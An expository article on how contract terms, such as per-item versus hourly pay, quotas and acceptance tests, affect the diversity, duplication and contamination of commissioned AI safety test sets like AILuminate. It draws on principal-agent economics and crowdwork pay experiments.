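# How contract terms and per-item payment shape the quality of AI safety test sets

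## What is bought when a safety test set is commissioned

A safety test set is a fixed collection of prompts that evaluators give an AI system to find out whether it produces harmful responses or has dangerous abilities. Researchers write many of these sets themselves, but sometimes a company or standards body writes a specification and pays an outside firm to supply the prompts. The contract terms determine what work earns the firm and its writers money, which somewhat affects the kind of prompts they supply and therefore how much people should trust the resulting safety score.

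Suppose a buyer orders 12,000 English prompts for delivery by 30 June, with 1,000 in each of 12 hazard categories, which are classes of harm such as hate or violent crime. Apart from the date, the order resembles a real one. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from the nonprofit consortium MLCommons that has two sets of this size, a practice set for developers and a confidential set for official grades. Outside suppliers wrote the prompts for both.

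### From specification to violation rate

Following one prompt through the process shows who does what. The buyer, the body that commissions the set, has written a specification for prompts about nonviolent crime, including fraud. It also sets the type of user making the request. AILuminate has two types. Naive users ask outright for something harmful, while knowledgeable users understand a little about safety filters and disguise the request, for instance by claiming to be AI safety researchers. In this example, a naive user asks for help with a fake charity appeal.

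The supplier, the firm or group contracted to deliver the set, assigns part of the work to a writer, who composes prompts such as the charity prompt and tags each with its category and user type. Each prompt or question is one item, and payment is usually per item. A reviewer, normally on the supplier's side, reads every item or only a sample, and approves, corrects or returns each one they read. On the due date, the supplier delivers a file with one row per item. AILuminate's suppliers also had to state for each row the original language, where the text came from, and whether a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, had generated or translated any of it.

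Once the buyer has accepted the file, the charity prompt goes to the system under test, and a judge decides whether the response breaks the test's rules. Only the response is judged, however alarming the prompt. Under AILuminate's rules, a response counts as violating if it breaks the rules for any category, so an answer to a fraud prompt that breaks only the rules on hate still counts. A group of language models judges the 12,000 answers, and people rate a small share as a check.

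The result is a violation rate, the share of responses that break the rules. In a category of 1,000 items, the charity prompt can move the rate by 0.1 percentage points. If forty other items in the category reword the same request, all 41 will tend to pass or fail together and can move the rate by about four points, so repetition makes the rate less precise. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, found that 166 of 210 safety benchmarks use pass-or-fail proportions like this one as their main or only measure.

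The supplier in effect sells the denominator of that fraction, but the numerator depends partly on how responses are judged. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites evidence that the choice of judging model, and even the wording of its instructions, can substantially change a reported result, so an odd score does not by itself mean the prompts are bad.

### The terms of the contract

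The delivery quota is the number of items the supplier must deliver, in total or per hazard category. Quotas per category are harder to meet than a total, because a supplier who runs out of ideas about defamation cannot make up the shortfall with more prompts about theft. The unit price is what the buyer pays for each item. The deadline is the date all items are due, and a bonus is an extra payment for work that meets a stated standard.

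The ownership clause determines who may publish, resell or reuse the items afterwards. For AILuminate, MLCommons owns everything and may release it to the public. The last element is the acceptance test, an inspection that a delivery must pass before the buyer pays. This inspection may involve only counting the rows.

A purchase of this kind usually involves two agreements about money, and the buyer writes only one of them. The buyer pays the supplier, and the supplier pays the writers, quite possibly in a different form. The main forms are these, with amounts that serve only as an illustration:

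| Form of pay | What the writer gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | A fixed payment for each item | $2 per prompt |
| Hourly pay | A fixed payment for time, whatever the output | $20 per hour |
| Quota pay | Payment only on finishing a set number of items | $100 for 50 prompts, nothing for 49 |
| Performance bonus | Extra payment for items that meet a stated standard of quality or difficulty | $5 more for a prompt that makes a named model fail |
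| Prize | A sum for the best entries, nothing for the rest | $1,000 for the writer whose prompts defeat the most models |

At ten prompts an hour, the first three forms come to the same $20 an hour. They part company when the pace changes. At twenty prompts an hour the piece rate brings in $40 and the hourly wage still brings in $20. Quota pay also rises to $40, provided the writer gets to the end of each block of fifty. (The name is unfortunate: the quota in quota pay belongs to one worker's wage, while a delivery quota belongs to the supplier's contract.)

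If a supplier pays writers by the hour but drops anyone who writes fewer than ten prompts an hour, the hourly wage starts to work like a piece rate. A buyer who sees only the supplier's price per item will not know this.

### What the buyer can and cannot see

Four properties of the delivered set determine how much the violation rate is worth:

- Diversity is the extent to which items differ in harm, user, phrasing and tactic. Analysts commonly measure it by converting each item into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and computing how far apart the items lie.
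- Difficulty is how likely an item is to make a system fail. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of items that draw a harmful response from a chosen group of systems.
- Duplication is the presence of near-duplicates, items that differ in wording but test essentially the same thing. Software counts the pairs whose embeddings lie closer together than some threshold, and a person has to decide whether the threshold is sensible.
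- Contamination is the exposure of a system in training to test items or close variants, which makes its score misleading. Evaluators look for the items in the training data, where they have access to it, or compare a system's score on published items with its score on similar unpublished ones.

Coverage, which is closely related to diversity, is how much of the intended range of harms, users and phrasings the items represent. Measuring it therefore requires a statement of the range the buyer intended.

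Practitioners have similar concerns. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse datasets for red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures. Twenty of them treated the work as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, a view that emphasizes attack success rate, coverage and diversity. Four warned that a set with broad coverage can still be redundant, because many of its prompts may differ by only a few words. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the interviews are weak evidence about professional suppliers.

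The item count, by contrast, is easy to check. The buyer opens the file on the day it arrives and sees 12,000 rows, 1,000 per category. Nothing else about the set is as easy to check. At two minutes an item, reading the whole delivery takes 400 hours, so the buyer will probably read a sample, and a sample is especially likely to miss repetition. If half the set consisted of near-duplicate pairs, 3,000 pairs in all, a reviewer who read 300 random items should expect to see both members of only about two pairs (3,000 × 300 × 299 ÷ (12,000 × 11,999) ≈ 1.9). Software is much better at finding near-duplicates, but the buyer has to think to run it.

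The difficulty of test items can be measured only by running them on actual models, and the result may not hold for the next model. It is also not obvious that a buyer should want the hardest items possible. *SafetyFlow* (2025), a system that builds safety benchmarks automatically, discards prompts that existing safeguards catch easily, such as a bare question about how to make a bomb. Ghosh and colleagues use almost the same question to illustrate what a test prompt is. Both choices are defensible, because a benchmark that ranks systems by their resistance to attack needs hard items, while one that sets a minimum standard needs obvious ones as well. A contract that asks only for "challenging prompts" leaves the supplier to guess which kind of benchmark the buyer wants.

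Buyers tend to discover contamination last, if at all, because they generally cannot inspect the training data of commercial systems. A test set may already be contaminated on delivery if a hurried writer paraphrased prompts from public datasets that models have trained on, and a clean set may leak a year later. The buyer has normally paid by the time a suspicious score appears.

### How open safety datasets are written

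*SafetyPrompts*, a systematic review by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, covers 144 open datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and December 2024. About half of them (70) are hand-written, and for most of these the researchers who published the dataset wrote the prompts themselves, so there was no supplier and no unit price. Datasets drawn from more natural conversations with a model, whether by crowdworkers or by entrants in online competitions, were much rarer.

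Another 26 datasets use templates, which are sentences with slots that the writer fills with different words to produce many items. HolisticBias, a test for social bias, combines 26 sentence templates, some with more than one slot, and around 600 descriptive terms into 459,800 test cases. That count is enormous, but it is a poor guide to how many different things the test covers.

Language models wrote everything in 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023. The model was most often a version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now very old. Many other recent datasets start with human-written prompts and use a model to generate more from them. One team, for example, expanded a small expert-written set of cyberattack instructions into 1,000 prompts.

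Reuse also grew quickly. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 took some or all of their entries from older datasets, compared with 10 of 43 in 2023. Röttger and colleagues see this as a sign that the field is maturing. A buyer of new prompts has reason to be less optimistic, because older public prompts are the most likely to have been in models' training data.

The 42 datasets with at most 1,000 entries tend to be written by their own authors, while the 21 with 100,000 or more come from templates or language models. An order for 12,000 prompts falls between these sizes. That is a lot for a few researchers to write in their spare time, but few enough that a firm could have people write them all by hand, or could plausibly claim to have done so when it hadn't.

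The review covers only datasets that anyone can download. Röttger and colleagues also looked at 29 releases of leading models and found that 16 reported safety results, and that 11 of those used undisclosed proprietary data. Purchased prompts seem more likely to be in private collections like these than in open ones, so the review cannot show how common purchased prompts are.

It also stops at the end of 2024. The nearest later survey, by Yu and colleagues, sorts its 210 benchmarks by the risks they address and how they measure them, not by who wrote the items. It does show that the product is still mostly a fixed list, since 186 of the 210 test on predefined data that does not change.

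Evidence on the writing itself is limited to individual cases. *SSP-Bench* (2026) has a language model write safety prompts from an instruction that resembles a supplier's brief: study the source material, do not copy it, produce something new, and keep to one to three sentences and under 500 characters. *SafetyFlow* fills quotas by generating extra prompts for categories that have too few. Because language models have improved so much since GPT-3.5, the share of one in five is probably too low for sets being built now, though nobody appears to have repeated the count.

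### How little dataset papers disclose about pay

None of these counts is about money. The review's codebook, printed with the preprint version, *SafetyPrompts* (2024), has 23 fields for each dataset, including the licence and the number of entries. One field records whether humans, machines or both created the data, but none records the supplier, price, form of pay or deadline.

The closest thing to a measurement concerns annotation, in which people mostly label or rate text instead of writing test prompts. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract reporting details for 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 natural language processing papers published from 2018 to 2025. The papers stated the number of items for 86.0% of tasks and the recruitment method for 90.4%, but released the annotators' guidelines for only 34.1% and mentioned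 training for 18.7%. The study lists compensation among the details that remain "substantially underreported". Reporting was worse for tasks that evaluate models than for tasks that build datasets.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues point out that annotators may have been paid even when a paper does not report it. Their sample favours papers that focus on annotation, so the true reporting rates may be even lower. Their 26 reporting categories include what annotators receive but not what a supplier charges the buyer.

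Some papers do give details. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark for advice from language models, states that two outside raters from the crowdwork platform Prolific earned £9 an hour. The figure appears in an answer to a question about compensation on the checklist of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human preferences between model responses, names its two vendors, Scale AI and Translated. It says Scale AI bases pay on the project, the skills required and the local cost of living, but gives no amount. Neither case involves people writing safety prompts.

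Ghosh and colleagues are more open than most about how MLCommons bought its prompts, and they list cost among the criteria for scoring bids. However, their account of the sourcing does not include the price, form of payment or deadline. Readers can therefore compare AILuminate's published prompts with the specification, but cannot connect any fault in a prompt to what its writer was paid.

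## Why payment per item rewards volume

A buyer who pays per item can count the items on delivery but cannot see how the writer spent their time. Economists call this a hidden-action problem. A principal wants work from an agent but cannot observe the agent's effort, so the principal ties pay to a visible result. In the simplest models, the agent has only one kind of effort to give and may give too little. A prompt writer has at least two kinds, because they can spend time finishing more prompts or making each prompt different from the last, and only finishing more prompts increases the row count.

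### The multitask model

The standard treatment is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Its running example is a dispute about paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as creative thinking, and drill students on what was tested.

Applied to prompts, a two-task version of the model goes like this. The writer spends effort t₁ on volume and t₂ on originality, at a personal cost C that depends on both. The buyer benefits from both but observes only a measure x of the first, and pays by a straight-line rule:

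pay = β + αx

Here β is a fixed sum and α is the piece rate. Hourly pay is the case where α is zero. The writer adds effort to each task until a little more would cost them as much as it earns:

C₁ = α and C₂ = 0

C₁ is the cost to the writer of slightly more effort on volume, and C₂ the same for originality. The zero is the source of the trouble. Nobody pays for originality, so the writer supplies only as much as they would supply anyway, out of interest or pride. (Holmstrom and Milgrom do allow for this. They assume that people are willing to work up to some limit without extra pay.)

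If volume were the writer's only task, the best piece rate would be α = B₁ / (1 + rC₁₁σ²), where B₁ is the value to the buyer of slightly more volume, r is the writer's aversion to risk, C₁₁ is how steeply the burden of effort rises, and σ² is the noise in the measure. Noise makes strong incentives expensive because it makes the writer's income uncertain. A row count has no noise, so σ² is zero and the formula reduces to α = B₁. On this reasoning, the buyer should pay the writer the full value of the extra volume, and paying per item is close to ideal.

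The second task changes the answer. With a noiseless count of volume and no measure of originality at all, the best piece rate becomes

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₂ is the value to the buyer of slightly more originality. The fraction is how much effort on originality the writer gives up for each extra unit of effort on volume. Suppose a unit of effort on volume is worth $3 to the buyer and a unit on originality is worth $2. If effort on volume takes nothing away from originality, the best rate is $3 per unit. If each unit of effort on volume displaces half a unit on originality, the best rate is $2, and if it displaces one and a half units, the best rate is zero. Beyond that point the formula gives a negative rate, which would mean charging writers for handing in prompts. Writers would respond by handing in fewer, so in practice the best rate is zero.

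Most of Holmstrom and Milgrom's results concern a more extreme case, in which the agent cares only about total effort and can shift it freely between tasks. That seems a fair description of someone spending an hour writing test items. The writer will then divide the hour between volume and originality only if an extra minute earns as much on either. Since originality earns nothing, any piece rate, however small, leads the writer to put all their effort into volume.

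Their best-known result follows from this and concerns a builder renovating a house. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, the best contract is a flat payment with no bonus for punctuality, even when the builder does not mind risk. A builder on a flat payment has no reason to prefer one task over another, so is willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks.

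The result applies only partly to test sets. A set full of rewordings is worse than a varied one but not worthless, so the case for abolishing piece rates is weaker than it is for the builder. That case also depends on whether writers on flat pay follow instructions, which is an empirical question. But the result still implies that the harder originality is to measure, the lower the piece rate should be. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that piece rates are relatively rare in manufacturing, and that firms using them often monitor quality carefully.

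They also suggest splitting the job rather than changing the pay formula. One worker should do the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another should do the tasks that are hard to measure, with weak ones. A supplier could pay one group by the hour to think up prompts and another group per item to format them and tag them by category.

### Two dollars an item

In a hypothetical case, a writer earns $2 per item and takes ten minutes to write an original prompt, which works out to $12 an hour. Writing a variation on an existing prompt, such as one where the fake charity collects for flood victims instead of orphans, takes two minutes, which works out to $60 an hour.

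A writer needs an original before writing variations. One original and four variations take 18 minutes and pay $10, or about $33 an hour. One original and forty variations pay nearly $55 an hour. An order for 12,000 items takes 2,000 hours if every item is original and 720 if only one in five is, but it costs $24,000 in writers' pay either way.

Now suppose the reviewer refuses to pay for any variation they detect. If they detect a share p, variations earn 60 × (1 − p) dollars an hour, which is more than the $12 from honest writing until p reaches 80%. That threshold depends only on the two writing times (1 − 2/10), and a reviewer who reads only a sample will fall far short of it. Software can detect a much larger share, but it has to catch 80% of variations before honest writing pays as well.

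A penalty works much better than non-payment alone. If the writer also loses F dollars for each detected variation, the break-even detection rate falls to 1.6 / (2 + F). A $2 penalty halves it to 40%, and a $14 penalty lowers it to 10%. But reviewers make mistakes, and whether two prompts test essentially the same thing is often debatable. With a $6 penalty and a reviewer who wrongly flags one original prompt in ten, an honest writer's expected earnings drop from $12 an hour to $7.20. Some honest writers will leave. Others will avoid any subject a colleague has already written about, so the buyer may not get some of the prompts it wanted.

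Lowering the piece rate does little by itself, although the multitask model seems to recommend it. At $1 an item, writers earn $6 an hour from originals and $30 from variations, so the ratio is still five to one and the threshold is still 80%. If writers could earn $10 an hour elsewhere, the cut would drive out those who write originals and keep those who write variations. A lower rate helps only when the buyer makes up the difference with a fixed payment, so that less of the writer's income depends on the number of items.

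Hourly pay goes all the way in that direction:

| Terms | Originals, per hour | Undetected variations, per hour | Detection rate at which originals pay as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 per item, detected variations unpaid | $12 | $60 | 80% |
| $1 per item, detected variations unpaid | $6 | $30 | 80% |
| $2 per item, plus a $2 penalty | $12 | $60 | 40% |
| $2 per item, plus a $6 penalty | $12 | $60 | 20% |
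| $12 per hour | $12 | $12 | None needed |

The last row makes hourly pay look better than it is. A writer on $12 an hour earns no more by writing variations, but also has no financial reason to work quickly. If they write four originals an hour instead of six, each one costs $3 instead of $2. They may also still submit variations to gain free time. If their supervisor expects six prompts an hour, they can write six variations in 12 minutes and rest for the other 48.

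Still, slow work by hourly writers often costs a buyer less than repetitive work by writers paid per item. If only one item in five is original and the variations are worthless, a buyer paying $2 an item pays $10 for each distinct prompt. A writer paid $12 an hour who produced only originals would have to slow from six prompts an hour to 1.2 before each prompt cost that much.

### What the supplier keeps

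A supplier can save money by lowering quality as well as by getting its writers to work faster. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, studied this problem for private prisons. They assume that a contract can specify a basic service but not every aspect of quality. Both sides can see when the unspecified aspects get worse, but neither can prove it to a court, so a contract can't enforce them. Economists call such quality noncontractible.

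In their model a manager can put effort e into cutting costs. This saves c(e) and reduces the value of the service to the buyer by b(e). From the point of view of everyone involved, the manager should continue until one more dollar of effort saves one dollar after subtracting the damage:

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1

A private contractor keeps the savings while the buyer suffers the damage, so the contractor continues until

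c′(e) = 1

The contractor doesn't count the damage to quality when deciding what to cut, so it cuts too much. Suppose a supplier of prompts can save $3,000 by dropping its second reviewer, but must spend $500 to reorganize the work, and the loss of quality costs the buyer $2,900. The supplier gains $2,500, but the two parties together lose $400. Hart and colleagues assume that cost cutting never does more damage than it saves. That may be too optimistic for test sets, because a misleading safety result could easily cost more than a reviewer's wages.

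In their model, the contractor also has a reason to improve quality, since the buyer may agree to pay extra for an improvement. The two split the gain equally, so the contractor does less than would be ideal, but at least as much as an employee, whom the employer can replace once the idea is known. Contracting out is always cheaper, while quality can be higher or lower. Doing the work in-house is clearly better only when cost cutting does serious damage and either improvements matter little or employees have nearly as much reason to make them as a contractor would. Researchers who write the prompts for their own benchmark arguably meet both conditions, since their names are on the paper.

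Competition between contractors would help if buyers could judge quality and go elsewhere, though buyers of prompts mostly cannot judge it before they purchase.

An order for 12,000 items at $4 each is a fixed-price contract. The two sides agree on $48,000 in advance, and every hour the supplier saves adds to its profit. The buyer could instead use a cost-plus contract, covering the supplier's costs and adding a fee. Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, found that cost-plus is the better choice when a project is more complex. An earlier version, *Incentive versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2000), extends the argument to in-house production, which is better than buying when the product is more complex.

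The reasoning is easiest to follow in the simplified version in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2003). Specifying a complicated project completely is expensive, so the specification may not cover what happens. A fixed price keeps costs down, but if the plan has to change, the two sides must haggle over a new price, and the haggling destroys value. Suppose a fixed price saves $5,000 compared with a cost-plus contract, but a mid-project change would waste $20,000 more. The fixed price is then better only if the chance of a change is below 25%.

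The buyer of a safety test set might redefine a hazard category after writers have finished 400 prompts for it. A supplier on a fixed price will then want more money to replace those prompts, or will argue that most of them still fit.

The evidence for this theory comes mainly from building work. Ibbs and colleagues surveyed buyers and contractors on 36 construction projects in the 1980s. Bajari and colleagues summarize the survey as finding that fixed prices were associated with lower costs and less administration for the buyer, but also with weaker incentives for quality, less flexibility and more adversarial relations. In their own data on private building contracts in Northern California, buyers were more likely to negotiate complex projects than to put them out to bid. This support is indirect because they take negotiation as a sign of cost-plus terms. Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis estimated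 in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* that the costs of adapting incomplete highway paving contracts averaged about ten percent of the winning bid.

It isn't obvious whether a set of prompts counts as complex. Each prompt is a sentence or two, and the number of rows is easy to specify. It is harder to define what makes a prompt different enough from the others, and most specifications are probably incomplete in this respect from the start.

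These two layers of payment can create opposing incentives. If a supplier receives $4 an item and pays its writers $12 an hour, the writers gain nothing from producing variations, but the supplier does, because an original costs it $2 in wages and a variation costs 40 cents. If only one item in five is original, the wage bill for 12,000 items falls from $24,000 to $8,640, and the supplier keeps the $15,360 difference. A manager can get more variations without asking for them, by raising the hourly target or telling reviewers to stop returning prompts for being too similar. Hourly wages protect the buyer only if the supplier has some other reason to limit variations, such as hoping for another order.

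The reverse arrangement also fails. Reimbursing the supplier's costs removes its reason to skimp, but if the supplier pays its writers $2 an item, each writer can still earn $60 an hour instead of $12 by writing 30 items rather than 6.

### The case for piece rates

Payment per item can still be sensible, because the buyer knows the total before work starts and nobody has to keep timesheets or watch people who work from home. Holmstrom and Milgrom predict that working from home should go with stronger performance pay, because an employer has little control over what else people do with their time there. They also point out that a magazine might pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage.

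Piece rates also raise output. The standard field study is Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000), which used data from the Safelite Glass Corporation, a windshield replacement company. When Safelite moved its workers to piece rates, output per worker rose by 44%, and profits rose too. Lazear's theory also predicted that the firm would attract more able workers and that the gap between fast and slow workers would widen, since fast workers gain most from the change.

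The same could happen with prompts. A writer who can produce an original in six minutes earns $20 an hour at $2 an item, and has good reason to choose that supplier over one that pays everyone $12 an hour. But windshields are much easier to pay for by the piece, because each car needs one and a customer is likely to notice if it leaks. In prompt writing, piece rates attract both writers who are quick at originals and writers who are quick at variations, and the second group earns more. How far Lazear's result applies therefore depends on how well the supplier can tell the two groups apart.

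### Predictions for test sets

The theory's clearest prediction is about duplication. Writers paid per item should produce more near-duplicates than writers paid by the hour, and the difference should shrink as detection improves or penalties rise. If non-payment is the only penalty, small improvements in detection from a low level should barely matter. The theory would lose support if writers repeated themselves equally often under both kinds of pay, or if duplication stayed just as high when writers knew that inspection was reliable.

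Diversity should fall for the same reason, but mostly within each writer's work. Hurried writers may well rely on different habits, so a supplier with a hundred writers could deliver a fairly varied set even if each writer is repetitive. Comparing pay schemes only by the diversity of the whole set could therefore miss the effect.

The effect on difficulty is less certain. Finding a disguise that gets a prompt past a safety filter takes time, and a flat price per item does not reward that time, so the average prompt should be easier. However, once a writer has found a disguise that works, reusing it takes two minutes. The resulting set could have a high attack success rate and still consist largely of one trick. A bonus for difficulty would encourage more reuse, because it rewards any prompt that succeeds, even if the disguise is not new.

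Piece rates should increase contamination on delivery, because paraphrasing a prompt from a public dataset is about as quick as varying one's own, and a reviewer who compares items only with each other will not catch it. The form of pay does not affect leaks after delivery, because the writer has already been paid. Those leaks depend on who profits from the set's future value. In the multitask model, people look after an asset when they own it, and a supplier that has sold all its rights in the prompts has little to lose, apart from its reputation, when the prompts turn up in somebody's training data.

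## What experiments on pay for online work have found

Nobody appears to have published a randomized trial that varies what people earn for writing safety prompts, so the theory's predictions about duplication and difficulty remain untested. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on crowdwork, in which people do short tasks online for small payments. The researchers randomly assign workers to different forms of pay, so differences in the results probably come from the pay rather than the kind of worker each offer attracts.

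Most of these experiments ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where a requester posts a task and a price. If the requester rejects the finished work, the worker earns nothing and their approval rating, which other requesters use to screen applicants, goes down. Even a "fixed" payment therefore depends a little on quality, which matters when interpreting some of the results.

### Higher pay for each task

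In one of the earliest experiments, by Mason and Watts (2009), visitors to a website put jumbled traffic-camera pictures back in order. This is difficult when traffic is slow because the pictures are only two seconds apart. According to The Penn Gazette's report on a lecture by Watts, people who were paid more sorted more pictures but were no more accurate.

*The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) and *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) both describe the extra money as a fixed payment for each task. The magazine's account of a talk describes it as a bonus for accuracy, which would make the result startling, but the papers are more likely to be right.

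On that reading, the multitask model predicts this result. Higher pay also did not make workers feel well paid. Yin and colleagues report that, in a survey after the task, workers said a fair price would have been higher than what they received, and those who were paid more named higher prices.

Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues (2011), in *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance*, also found that higher pay did not improve quality. Quality rose with intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in the work or its purpose. A buyer might therefore improve quality more by telling writers what a test set is for than by paying them ten cents more per prompt, though this extrapolates a long way from a result about simple tasks.

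### Quota pay and hourly pay

Mason and Watts also compared a piece rate with quota pay and found that quota pay produced better work for less money. The finding is about workers' wages, so it isn't evidence that a delivery quota makes prompts better.

Ikeda and Bernstein (2016), in *Pay It Backward*, tried a similar form of pay in a field experiment. For 20 days, 300 people in Japan carried a phone app that asked them to fill in a short survey whenever their reception was poor. Each survey took two or three minutes, and the request expired if they ignored it for five. One group earned ¥50, about 40 cents, for each survey. Another earned ¥500 for every ten surveys and nothing for an unfinished set. (The remaining groups received phone-bill discounts or catalogue gifts, neither of which had a clear effect on how many surveys people completed.)

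The completion rate for survey requests was 49% among people paid for each survey and 57% among people paid for every ten. The researchers also checked a sample of the locations people typed in against their phones' GPS records. The typed locations were correct 89.2% of the time under pay per survey and 88.6% under pay per ten, which is no real difference. Paying per ten surveys therefore increased the amount of work without improving its quality, perhaps because typing the name of the station one is standing in leaves little room for improvement.

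In a later questionnaire, 62% of the workers who responded ranked pay per task first. One complaint about pay in bulk was that unfinished sets earned nothing. If applied to prompt writers, this rule could also harm the quality of their work. Under a contract that pays $100 for 50 prompts, someone who runs out of ideas after 44 earns nothing unless they write six more, which they could do in 12 minutes by writing quick variations.

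Mao and colleagues made the comparison most relevant to choosing between piece rates and hourly wages. They used a task from Planet Hunters, where volunteers look for planets around distant stars. A planet passing in front of its star dims the light slightly, and workers look for these dips, called transits, on a graph of the star's brightness. The researchers added simulated transits to 250 of 1,000 graphs, so they knew many of the right answers.

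Researchers randomly assigned 356 workers to be paid per graph, per marked transit or per minute. In a pilot, workers had changed how they worked in response to the rates, and those paid per marked transit had earned almost $11 an hour. The researchers therefore adjusted the rates for the main experiment so that everyone would earn roughly $5 an hour.

| Form of pay | Earnings per hour | Seconds per graph | Marks per graph | Share of marks that were correct | Share of transits found |
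|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.0331 per graph | $5.58 | 21 | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| $0.0197 per mark | $4.80 | 28 | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% |
| $0.08 per minute | $4.80 | 35 | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% |

Workers paid per graph were the fastest and missed the most. Workers paid per minute spent 62% longer on each graph and did better on both measures of accuracy. At these rates, a graph cost 4.6 cents when workers were paid per minute and 3.3 cents when they were paid per graph, so the buyer would pay 40% more for gains of about five and four percentage points. That could be poor value for a buyer who can collect several opinions on each graph.

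Pay per mark is the closest of the three to pay per prompt, because the worker decides how many marks to make and an extra one takes only seconds. Workers paid per mark made 41% more marks than workers paid per minute, who earned the same hourly wage, and a larger share of their marks were wrong. Mao and colleagues suggest that this need not be dishonest, since workers may unconsciously "see" more transits when they are paid for each one. On the hardest graphs, however, workers paid per mark found more of the real transits than workers paid per graph, and some of their extra guesses were right.

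As one would expect, the hourly wage led to more inactivity, but the effect was mild. Workers paid per minute were inactive for 14.9% of their time, compared with about 10% in the other groups. The researchers had limited abuse by ending the session after three minutes of inactivity, requiring at least five seconds on each graph, and allowing no more than eight marked transits per graph. Without those limits, results might have differed much more between the forms of pay.

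Unpaid volunteers had marked the same graphs earlier. They found 51.8% of the transits, and 65.6% of their marks were correct, so they were about as good as the paid workers. Their accuracy fell less than the paid workers' did as the graphs became harder. However, they used a somewhat different interface, and some were keen amateur astronomers.

### Bonuses for better work

*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) tested payments that, unlike those above, depended on the quality of the work. Workers were paid 50 cents to find 20 spelling mistakes planted in an article of 500 to 700 words. Some could earn a $1 bonus by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. In an experiment with 1,000 workers in six groups, workers offered this bonus found on average 1.3 more mistakes than workers offered no bonus.

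Workers who received the extra dollar regardless of what they found also found 1.3 more mistakes, which is unexpected given Mason and Watts's results. However, making the bonus conditional reduced the average cost per worker from $1.50 to $0.97, because not everyone earned it.

A follow-up with 451 workers varied the size of the bonus. Five cents made no noticeable difference, while 50 cents and $1 did. Overall, an extra dollar of bonus went with 1.4 more mistakes found, but the returns diminished as the bonus grew. The standard for earning the bonus mattered less. Workers improved by similar amounts whether they had to find 25% or 75% of the mistakes others found, although the evidence for the 25% group was weaker. A standard of 100% produced no clear gain, perhaps because some workers gave up.

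Workers who had to find "at least 5" mistakes to earn the bonus found 1.9 fewer than workers who had to find 25%, although both thresholds came to five of the 20 mistakes. Similarly, among workers with no bonus, those who knew they would be paid for finding a single mistake found 1.5 fewer than those who had no such guarantee. Telling workers exactly how little is enough seems to lower the quality of their work. An acceptance test in a contract sets a very low minimum of this kind if it only counts rows, and suppliers presumably learn about it quickly.

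Ho and colleagues then tried other tasks. They invited 800 workers to say which of 20 pairs of pictures were identical. A $1 bonus for getting 80% right worked better than anything else they tried, including a flat payment of $1.50. But the same bonus made no significant difference for 220 workers copying out handwriting or for 400 transcribing speech in heavy accents.

They attribute this to whether a task is effort-responsive, meaning that people can do it better by trying harder. Each extra minute workers spent was associated with 0.42 more spelling mistakes found and 0.17 more correct answers about pictures. In the transcription tasks, workers who took longer did no better. Handwriting left little room for improvement, since workers without a bonus already got 95.2% of the words right. Speech left more room, at 75.4%, but a bonus probably doesn't help people make out words they otherwise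 couldn't. Four tasks are too few to prove this explanation, but it agrees with a review by Camerer and Hogarth of 74 papers, mostly on laboratory experiments, which found that incentives help on tasks where trying harder improves performance.

Two years earlier, Yin and colleagues had found that workers performed about equally well whatever the size of their bonus, but that changing the bonus between tasks affected their performance. Workers did two short tasks for a cent each, either clicking buttons quickly or finding five differences between two pictures, and could earn a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents on each. When the bonus rose from 4 to 32 cents, workers improved by 49 more clicks than those whose bonus stayed at 4. When it fell from 32 to 4 cents, workers found 0.76 fewer differences on the second task, relative to those whose bonus stayed at 32. Workers apparently judged each bonus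 against the last one. The researchers kept only people who could say correctly whether the bonus had changed, so the effect may be smaller in an ordinary workforce.

*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 financial, social and mixed incentive schemes and found that few had much effect. Workers were more accurate than the control group when their pay depended on predicting what other workers would answer. Penalizing workers for disagreeing with others also helped.

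Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, varied instructions as well as pay. They recruited 307 annotators on Prolific to judge from photographs of 100 building entrances whether a wheelchair user could get in. Some annotators were told only that the entrance must be accessible without another person's help. Others were given specific rules, such as that a doorstep may be at most 2 cm high and that ramps need a handrail, and the rest were given a less complete version of those rules. Everyone received £4.50, and some could earn another £3 if at least 8 of 10 randomly chosen answers were correct.

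Annotators given the full rules got 85.6% right, compared with 76.8% for those given incomplete rules and 74.9% for those given the standard. The bonus raised overall accuracy only from 78.2% to 80.1%. Its effect was statistically clear only among annotators with the full rules, who reached 86.7% with it. The bonus also slowed annotators from 2.47 to 3.14 seconds per image.

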